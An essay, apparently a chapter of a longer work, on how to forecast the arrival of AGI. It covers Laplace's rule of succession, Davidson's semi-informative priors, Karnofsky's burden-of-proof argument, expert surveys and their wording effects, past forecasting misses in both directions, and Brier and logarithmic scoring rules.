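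Norton thinks the principle combines a truism, that people with no reason to favour one alternative shouldn't favour it, with the mistaken assumption that probabilities can always express this attitude. In his view, a completely ignorant person has equal support for "this century" and "this century or next", which probabilities don't allow unless the chance of "next century" is zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other critics would have such a person give a range, perhaps from 0 to 1, or no probability. Defenders answer that unequal probabilities would imply knowledge that the person doesn't have.

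I would be surprised if anyone had to settle this before forecasting AGI, since hardly anybody is as ignorant about it as about bloxors.

Most people know at least that researchers have tried for decades to build advanced AI without succeeding, and that ambitious technologies rarely work in the first year of attempts. A better method can start from those two facts.

### Laplace's rule of succession

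The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if she knows only that it has risen every day so far. Dividing the number of sunrises by the number of days gives 100%, even after three days, which is too confident. The same method would give AGI a 0% chance every year until it arrived.

Laplace assumed instead that the event has the same unknown chance, p, on every trial, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. To apply this to AGI, treat each year as a trial that succeeds if somebody builds it. Now picture p as a point dropped at random on a line from 0 to 1. Each year, drop another point at random, and count the year as a success if it lands to the left of the first. If n years have all failed, the original point must be the leftmost of n + 1 points. Each point is equally likely to be leftmost, so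 the chance of n failures in a row is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + 1 failures is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next year fails as well, given that the first n did:

P(next year fails) = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

This is the rule of succession. A simple way to remember it, from Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then calculate the proportion as usual.

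Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report from 2021 for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), applies the rule to AGI. Davidson starts the clock in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. By the end of 2020, 65 years had failed, counting 1956 itself. The chance of failure in all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 was therefore 66/67 × 67/68 × … × 81/82. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 66/82, or 80%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 was 20%. (Davidson's own text counts 64 failed years, which also gives about 20%.)

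He doesn't believe this figure. Epoch AI points out that, by the same rule, the people at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on the length chosen for each trial. It falls to 83% with two-year trials and rises to 99% with one-month trials.

### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's basic method but lets the user choose four inputs. One is the start date, before which failures are weak evidence. Another is what counts as a trial, such as a year. The most important is the first-trial probability, the chance that the first trial succeeds, which Laplace's rule sets at one half. The last is the number of "virtual successes", which determines how quickly failures lower the estimate.

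With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is 1/(N + n). Multiplying the chances of failure over the next m years, and cancelling as before, gives

P(no AGI in the next m years) = (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + m)

Setting N at 2 gives Laplace's rule. In general, the formula gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the first N − 1 years of trying.

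More virtual successes represent more confidence in the starting estimate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years pass without success. With one virtual success, the chance of success in the next year falls to 1/150. With ten, it falls only to 1/105, and with a tenth of one, it falls to 1/600. Davidson finds the last two changes unreasonable and prefers to use between a half and one virtual success.

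To choose the first-trial probability, Davidson compares AGI with several kinds of past achievement. He most trusts the comparison with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists 11, which took a median of 75 years, and allows for the failures that a list of successes leaves out. His cautious estimate from this group is a 25% chance of AGI within 100 years of effort, which means a first-trial probability of about 1/300. The rate at which technologies have transformed work and society suggests a figure below 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in a given year, suggest something similar, though he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

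He also checks whether his method would give implausible results when applied to other technologies. If scientists are trying to build ten transformative technologies and he expects an average of less than 0.5 to arrive per decade, he can't give each of them a high annual chance. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess.

The table shows how this choice changes the forecast, with a start in 1956 and one virtual success. The last column is a new calculation using Davidson's formula, covering 71 failed years and the ten years after them. It assumes that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026.

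| First-trial probability | AGI within 100 years of 1956 | AGI in 2021–2036 | AGI in 2027–2036, if not before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 20% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 7.7% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 9.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

For Davidson's best guess, the probability drops from 4.2% to 2.6% almost entirely because the period is shorter. Over the sixteen years from 2027 to 2042, it is still 4.1%.

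His most interesting finding is that past failure is only weak evidence against AGI arriving soon, even though people often point out that researchers have been promising thinking machines since the 1950s and still haven't built one. Someone who thought in 1956 that AGI had a 1 in 300 chance of arriving each year should have expected a long wait, so 65 years without it lower their estimate only to 1 in 365. Someone who started with Laplace's 1 in 2 should be very surprised by the same record. Their estimate falls much further, to 1 in 67, but that is still higher than 1 in 365.

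A very low forecast therefore has to rest mostly on reasons other than the decades of failed attempts. A person might have good reasons of that kind, but to get a 0.1% chance of AGI in 2021–2036 from this formula alone, she would have to have thought in 1956 that AGI would need almost 16,000 years of work to have an even chance.

### Years, researchers and computing power

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore also counts each 1% increase in the total work AI researchers have done as a trial. He chooses the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year would get the same forecast as it did with calendar years. AI had been growing at about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers, so its trials accumulate faster. This raises his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

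In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. Computing was getting cheaper and companies were spending more on it, so he expected a great many such trials by 2036. His initial central estimate for this version was 15%, partly because he gave half the weight to versions that start counting trials only once researchers could afford computing power comparable to a brain's.

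Davidson can avoid a problem with Laplace's rule, in which trivial changes such as dividing years into months alter the answer. If he fixes the chance of success over the first 20 years at, say, 10%, dividing those years into months doesn't matter, because each month gets a correspondingly smaller chance. But his answer still changes by a factor of almost four depending on whether he uses years, researchers or computing power, a choice like that between the length and volume of a cube. He has to argue that one measure is more relevant than another, or average them.

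He averages them and sets aside some probability for AGI being impossible. His central estimate gives 30% of the initial weight to each of the three measures and 10% to impossibility, which results in an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The chance by 2036 ranges from 1% with pessimistic inputs, including 20% on impossibility, to 18% with optimistic ones.

Each year without AGI raises the probability that it is impossible, because failure is certain if AGI is impossible but not if it is possible. If the first yearly trial has a 1/300 chance of success, 65 failures raise the probability of impossibility from 10% to only 12%. With Laplace's starting chance of one half, they would raise it to 88%, because success would have been very likely by then if AGI were possible. This is another reason to distrust such an optimistic starting probability.

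### Progress since 2021

All these figures leave out what AI systems can do. Davidson excluded this deliberately, to give people a starting point they could adjust, but it is a serious omission. Laplace's rule would give a 20-year-old a 1 in 22 chance of dying in the next year and a 90-year-old only 1 in 92, because the older person has survived more years. This is backwards because the rule leaves out ageing. Similarly, the rule counts a year without AGI as a failure and lowers the chance for the next year, even if researchers got much closer.

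In 2021, Davidson thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, since the best systems of the day were nowhere near AGI. That correction has become much harder to justify. The largest system he considered was GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million to train. Since then, models have reached the top of an expert-level mathematics test, and Astra has made its enormous jump on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. Costs have also outrun one of his assumptions. He considered two figures for the most expensive training run by 2036, $100 million and $100 billion. When someone asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million, he said it had cost more. (This doesn't simply raise the forecast. In the computing version, faster growth means that more trials have already failed, as well as that more are coming.)

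People can disagree about what progress in AI means, and so about how much it should change the estimate. A formula that ignores progress can't settle that disagreement. Suppose someone judges that the results of the past six years were ten times as likely (an invented figure) if AGI is going to arrive by 2036 as if it isn't. Her odds should then rise tenfold, which takes Davidson's 2.6% to 21% and Laplace's 12% to 58%. But a person who agrees with Marcus that models can excel at tests without becoming reliable in open-ended work might have expected much the same results in either case. For him the factor could be two, which would raise 2.6% to only about 5%.

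### Where the inputs come from

One objection to Davidson's model is that AI research has no clear start date, so he tests several. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, starting in 2000 gives 4.8% by 2036, and starting in 1650, roughly when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning in symbols, gives 2.3%. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, the figure is 0.2%. He replies that an ancient year should count for less than a modern one, because technology advanced so slowly then. When he weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, those before 1956 count as 139 to 220 modern years, and the forecast rises to about 3%.

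Treating every year as having the same underlying chance is also odd, because nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson answers with models in which researchers must complete several independent tasks, so the yearly chance of success starts near zero, rises for some decades and slowly declines. If he keeps the total chance over the first century the same, these models give a slightly higher figure for 2036 than the simple model, because they move probability from the early years to later ones. But they don't assume that any particular number of tasks remains unfinished. Someone who knew that four of five tasks were still ahead would have reason to give a lower figure.

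The more serious complaint is that most of the inputs come from intuition, and Davidson agrees. He calls his choices highly subjective, doesn't think a second significant figure means anything, and says others could reasonably differ from his first-trial estimates by a factor of three or more. So the range from 1% to 18% is what follows from assumptions he finds plausible. It isn't a margin of error like a poll's, and a reader with different intuitions can arrive at a probability outside it without making a mistake.

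Much of the subjectivity lies in choosing the reference class, the set of past cases to compare AGI with. Reviewers suggested comparing it with "crazy-hard" ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and flying to the Moon. That comparison seems to imply a tiny probability, although people have flown to the Moon. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander borrows the term "reference class tennis" for disputes in which each side keeps answering the other's comparison with one of its own, and repeats the advice that the only way to win is not to play.

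Davidson also relies on comparisons, but he uses several and weights them by relevance. This is better than picking one, since a forecaster could pick whichever one suited their view. But somebody still has to judge that mathematical conjectures are a poor comparison and ambitious technologies a good one. With his model, readers can see how much each decision matters. Two people who disagree about AGI by 2036 can find out whether they disagree about the start date, which hardly matters when the first-trial probability is low, or about how hard the problem looked to begin with.

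### Karnofsky and the burden of proof

Many people would find even 8% too high, and would say that a claim as strange as transformative AI this century needs extraordinary evidence. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky takes this reaction seriously and says he shared it at first. He was co-head of Open Philanthropy when he wrote the essay, and he discloses that the organization had produced three of the four sets of reports he relies on, including Davidson's.

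He suggests that "that's too wild" usually means that a claim seems very unlikely when looked at in some simple way. When a founder says that her start-up will be the next Google, people think of the vast number of start-ups that didn't become the next Google. That comparison supplies a prior, and the founder then has to explain what makes her company different. A burden of proof, in this sense, is the gap between the prior and the probability someone wants to defend.

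Karnofsky wanted to defend a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100 that AI will be able to automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. AGI as Davidson defines it could do all that work, so Davidson's figures can serve as a rough prior. To move from that prior to Karnofsky's forecast for each date, the additional evidence would have to be more likely if such AI is coming by then than if it isn't, and one can calculate how many times more likely.

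| By | Davidson's prior | Karnofsky's probability | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | 10% (he says more) | 1.3 times |
| 2060 | 13% | 50% | 7 times |
| 2100 | 20% | 67% | 8 times |

Karnofsky concludes that the burden isn't enormous. That seems right, but the burden isn't trivial for the later dates. Evidence that is eight times as likely on one view as on the other is fairly strong. He promises to supply it elsewhere, from details of AI research.

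Karnofsky also examines a prior that is far less favourable to his view. He had put the probability that this is the most important century in history at 15% to 30%. If humanity's past and future together last between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, a century picked at random has at best a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. Karnofsky replies that ours isn't a random century. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier ones combined, and people began building computers less than a century ago. After allowing for our place near the beginning of a possibly very long future, he arrives at about 1 in 1,000. He admits that this is still about a hundredfold short of the probability he needs, before he considers other evidence. But a century could see transformative AI without being the most important one, so a sceptic can't use this prior directly against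 a forecast that transformative AI will arrive.

The economic prior is more relevant. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, while Karnofsky thinks AI of this kind could make it grow by 100% a year or more. But he notes that growth accelerated over most of human history, and that one projection of the longer trend implies growth above 30% a year at some point between 2043 and 2065. He gives that projection little weight because its model fits the industrial revolution poorly, and the recent steady growth makes him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036. Halperin's reading of interest rates suggests that steady growth is still a reason for doubt in 2026, though less about AGI than about transformative AI.

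Karnofsky also considers the record of AI hype, which he thinks people exaggerate, and many people's tendency to overrate their own cause. He dislikes priors as general as the last one because somebody may really live in the most important century, and a habit of dismissing all such claims would reliably lead that person to the wrong answer. This is a good objection to refusing to look at evidence, but not to starting with a low probability. A doctor should assume that a patient probably doesn't have a rare disease, even though she will be wrong about the few who do, as long as she orders the test when the symptoms fit and believes the result.

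Sceptics have a burden of proof too. To get from Davidson's 20% chance of AGI by 2100 down to one in a thousand, a sceptic needs evidence that is 250 times as likely if AGI won't arrive by then as it is if AGI will.

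## Experts' forecasts, and how earlier ones turned out

Someone who starts from a prior such as Davidson's 20% by 2100 needs evidence to revise it. Few people outside the field can assess a machine learning paper, but they can ask what experts expect. At the end of 2026, expert forecasts range from 2027 to the end of the century, partly because experts disagree and partly because they have answered different questions.

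### What experts now expect

Four sets of forecasts cover most of the range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the views of superforecasters and of a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI venues, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises the fourth round. Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit a forecast. The AI Futures Project is a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. It revised its dates in November, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues explain in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).

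| Forecasters | Date of answers | What has to arrive | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, recognised by most of the panel | 2050, if before 2100 |
| The same, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts' survey | December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
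| AI Impacts' survey | December 2024 | Machines that could take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | One system that passes a long Turing test, assembles a model car and passes tests of knowledge and programming | October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that outdoes the best human AI researchers | 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |

The Forecasting Research Institute counts a system as AGI if it is on sale, costs no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. (A footnote to the same post gives a harder standard, outperforming the best humans.) Its panel forecast whether and when most of its members would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gives this an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it does happen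 by then, an even chance by 2050. A person who gave all the median answers would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%, and would not reach 50% until about 2057.

Individual experts' forecasts are often far from the median. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts on all subjects came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

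In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for that round, and about a tenth of the recipients replied. It analysed 1,580 replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because their employers publish less than they used to, as Portfolio notes. The results appeared in September 2026, 21 months after the answers were collected, so the respondents hadn't seen GPT-5 or Astra.

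The AI Futures Project gives the earliest date, for a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Its authors all think this will probably happen in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, which they are calling for. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

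A report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did the most to change the minds of Lifland and colleagues. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of their model.

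Others have changed their forecasts less. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people are overreacting. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65% in late November, according to Inc. Russia.

Sceptics are less inclined to give dates. Neither Marcus's doubts about reliability nor LeCun's about language models imply a particular year, though Marcus has a bet with Brundage that runs to the end of 2027. But the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped Kokotajlo's group with its timelines, discusses his reasons with some sympathy. It had expected superhuman coders to take about three times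 as long as the others did.

Two broader surveys suggest that many researchers share some of this doubt. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that the AI association AAAI surveyed 475 researchers for a study published in March 2025, and that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. When the website Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, 52% said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough and only 4% said that nobody can build it, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

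But two-thirds of the Cybernews sample also said that AGI exists already or will within five years. At least 19 of the 103 must therefore expect AGI that soon and think it needs a breakthrough, so people who think a breakthrough is needed don't always think AGI is far away. About 23 people said that AGI already exists, but only about 20 said that present methods are sufficient to produce it. The others presumably chose "may be sufficient", which seems inconsistent with saying that AGI already exists.

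### How wording changes an expert's answer

The dates 2042 and 2098 come from the same survey. For the first, AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the second, it asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second date shouldn't be later than the first. The gap was larger in the 2023 round, where the 2,778 researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

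AI Impacts told respondents to consider what was feasible, whatever employers decided to adopt. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, therefore gives a poor explanation of the later date when it says that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability.

The surrounding questions may have had more influence. Before estimating when all labour would be automated, respondents estimated when particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, would be automated, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last. A person who has just imagined the hardest job to automate is likely to pick a later date than someone who considers "every task" in the abstract. AI Impacts puts the two questions to different people, so the gap doesn't mean that any individual contradicted himself. AI Impacts says it doesn't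 know why the gap is so large.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some respondents named the years in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while others gave probabilities for fixed dates. A consistent person would give the same forecast either way, but the researchers who gave probabilities implied later arrival than those who gave years. For example, a researcher might answer "20 years" when asked when the chance will reach 50%, but "30%" when asked for the chance within 20 years. One possible reason is that asking when the chance will reach 90% assumes that it will.

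Each respondent supplies only three points, so to get a single date an analyst has to fit a curve to each set of points and then combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that both steps require judgement. It also pools the answers about tasks and occupations, which gives an even chance by 2073. A journalist could therefore honestly report the 2023 survey as predicting 2047, 2073 or 2116. In practice, the 2047 result, for tasks, got far more coverage.

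Wording also caused trouble in a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match. The institute reported the average answers as probabilities, such as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" may be quite certain that the other 77% will be right. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that even the slow description was extremely ambitious and that respondents could not reject all three. It later adds the question's exact wording, which exposed the problem with the percentages. The institute corrected its report, as readers acknowledge in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

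### Forecasts that were too early

The best-known failed forecasts came from the founders of the field. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965, Simon wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years of any work a man can do. In 1967, Marvin Minsky predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

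Luke Muehlhauser reviewed this history for Open Philanthropy in *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016). He places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, but finds that people commonly exaggerate how extreme the most famous predictions were. For example, the Dartmouth workshop proposal claimed only that a carefully selected group could make a significant advance on one or more of the problems in a summer, though people often say its organisers expected to solve AI in that time. Not everyone in the field shared Simon's optimism, either. When the British researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in 1972, nearly all thought human-level machines were at least 20 years away, and many chose 50 years or more.

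According to Muehlhauser, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect. The enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. So the joke that AGI has been 20 years away for 70 years is unfair to most of the people who worked on AI during those years.

Bold predictions have become common again. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. It had settled five by September 2026, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 failed. So did three predictions for 2025: Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join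 the workforce. Five predictions chosen for being loud are weak evidence about experts in general, but they show that well-informed people still make bold predictions about AI that fail.

### Forecasts that were too late

Forecasters who answered precise questions have instead mostly underestimated AI progress since 2025. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, checked many of their answers, including his own mistakes, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best systems reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

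He was more optimistic than most. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard ones by the end of 2026. A published score soon reached 33%, and Todd puts the best at 53% by the end of 2025. In spring 2026, the institute asked experts for the longest software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time it takes a human expert. The longest was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

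Earlier forecasters did worse. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for a tournament on catastrophic risks. They forecast and deliberated in stages over four months, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts on the subject gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems achieved this in July 2025.

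Forecasts about mathematics have missed by the widest margin. The researchers who answered AI Impacts in December 2024 expected AI to first solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Murphy and colleagues' panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2040. OpenAI claimed a solution in September 2026, and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, followed in November. Recognition of either could take years, but Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT completed a series of independent technical checks of the Riemann proof by November 27, and that the proof passed all the main ones. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw progress of this kind, in a forecast that Marcus had called "pure fantasy".

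Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Developments that company leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. This assessment of the leaders is more favorable than the ledger's record of failures, mainly because Todd considers how late a prediction came true, while the ledger records only whether it came true by its deadline.

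The long list of misses is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because several may come from a single mistake. Todd explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the previous year's unusually fast progress would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did this would have predicted too little progress on coding, mathematics and software tasks. Many of the questions also concerned tests with easily checked answers. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

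The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey about 2025 in which a separate group of forecasters had median forecasts that were about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The group expected human-level AI early, with a median of 2030, but that doesn't explain its accuracy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that those who expected it by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. We therefore can't tell who is right about AGI from how well they predict the next year's test scores.

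### Forecasts that moved both ways

At the end of 2024, the Metaculus median for its general AI system was 2031. By July 2026 it had moved to October 2032. A median can move later without any bad news for AI. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year, the median date is always between six and seven years away, so every year without AGI moves that date a year later. Metaculus's median moved at roughly that pace. AI Impacts' dates came closer as the years passed, which requires either new evidence or a change of mood.

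Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In April 2025 his group published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely year, but its members' medians were later. At the end of 2025, he said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his own forecast was now "around 2030" (The Independent, *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for an automated coder (AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers) from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecast of superhuman researchers in 2027 followed in November.

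Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also graded their group's scenario in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They estimate that by August events had moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. They count public attention to AI as their biggest numerical error, and acknowledge that the Chinese government doesn't seem to have merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described. The scenario was too cautious about revenue, giving the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by Todd's figures.

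Eli Lifland allowed for argument risk when he used the group's first model. The model forecast superhuman coders in December 2028, but he suspected it had mistakes he hadn't found, so he set his own median at 2030. In August 2026 he was glad he had, and he added time again, though less than before. He was right to suspect the models, but METR's report in November showed progress far faster than the new model had led the group to expect, so its error was in the opposite direction from the one he had allowed for.

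### Rutherford and Szilard

In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon after reading about the speech in a newspaper. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky uses history of this kind to argue that an important technology can still seem decades away a few years before it arrives, even to the people who will build it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he achieved one.

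People remember these stories because the experts were wrong, and forget the cases where a physicist dismissed an idea and nothing came of it. Other anecdotes, such as the one about Simon and his chess computer, support the opposite case. Measuring how often experts are wrong when they call something distant would require a list of everything they called distant, which Yudkowsky doesn't have. Fermi may not have been badly calibrated, since he left a 10% chance that he was wrong. At most, the anecdotes show that a technology could arrive within five years even when leading experts call it decades away.

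### How to score a forecaster

One can use a formula called a scoring rule to grade every forecast a person has made, instead of choosing anecdotes. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A person who gives an event 80% scores 0.2², or 0.04, if it happens and 0.8², or 0.64, if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the person gave to what actually happened. The same forecast scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better under both rules.

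Suppose three people each make 100 predictions of which 80 come true. One says 99% every time, one says 80% and one says 50%.

| Stated probability | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.196 | 0.93 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The person who says 80% wins under both rules. For the Brier score one can see why by writing *p* for the share of events that happen and *q* for the stated probability. The average score is then

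p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part is the same for everyone, and the second is zero only when the stated probability matches the share of such forecasts that come true. With *p* at 0.8, someone who says 99% adds 0.19², or about 0.036, to the 0.16 that everyone gets. So a person who wants a good score has no reason to sound more or less sure than she is.

The two rules rank the other two people differently. The one who says 99% does better than the one who says 50% under the Brier score but worse under the logarithmic score, because the Brier score for a single forecast can never exceed 1, while the logarithmic score has no upper limit. Someone who gives 1% to an event that happens scores 4.6. Saying "never" about AGI amounts to giving it 0%, and if AGI then arrived, the forecaster would have an infinite logarithmic score, which no later success could offset.

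On the Mathematical Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and a logarithmic score of 3.77. The experts' 8.6% gets 0.84 and 2.45. Both did much worse than a forecast of 50%, which would get 0.25 and 0.69. But as with calibration, one question proves little. A fair comparison needs a long series of questions, including some on which the forecasters disagreed.

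### What a layperson can check

The philosopher Alvin Goldman writes in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) that a layperson choosing between rival experts can look at their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, any interests or biases that may affect them, and how their past claims turned out.

A forecaster's track record can be useful even to someone who can't follow the forecaster's reasoning. Goldman's example is an astronomer who predicts an eclipse. A layperson can't calculate the date, but can look up on the day and see whether the sky goes dark. For this to work, the prediction has to be definite. The investor Nathan Benaich grades his own predictions each year in his *State of AI Report*, and counts a prediction with several conditions as right only if all of them are met. Of last year's ten, two were right, five partly right and three wrong.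 This year's list ends with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that Benaich doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone will grade that prediction.

It also helps to check the date of a forecast. Voss's article, published on October 12, 2026, had a headline about Kokotajlo pushing his AGI forecast back to 2034. He had made that revision in January and had moved his dates earlier twice since then. A month after the article, he and his colleagues moved them to 2027.

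Some forecasters also have a stake in what they predict. A company raising money gains if investors believe that AGI is close. A critic whose audience comes for scepticism could lose by changing his mind, as could a campaigner who wants governments to act quickly. Yet in Todd's comparison, the executives were more accurate than the superforecasters, who had no commercial interest, even though the executives had the most obvious motive to exaggerate.

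Experts' forecasts can mislead a layperson, even when every expert is honest, if people who already believe AGI is near are more likely to join the field. Suppose that 10% of 100,000 graduates believe this, and that 20% of the believers go to work on AGI but only 2% of the others do. The field then has 2,000 believers and 1,800 doubters, so more than half of the experts think AGI is near, although nobody has learned anything on the job. Survey organisers' choice of whom to ask has a similar effect. AI Impacts invites people who publish academic papers, so it probably hears from too few people inside the leading companies. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in an earlier collection came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger had interviewed.

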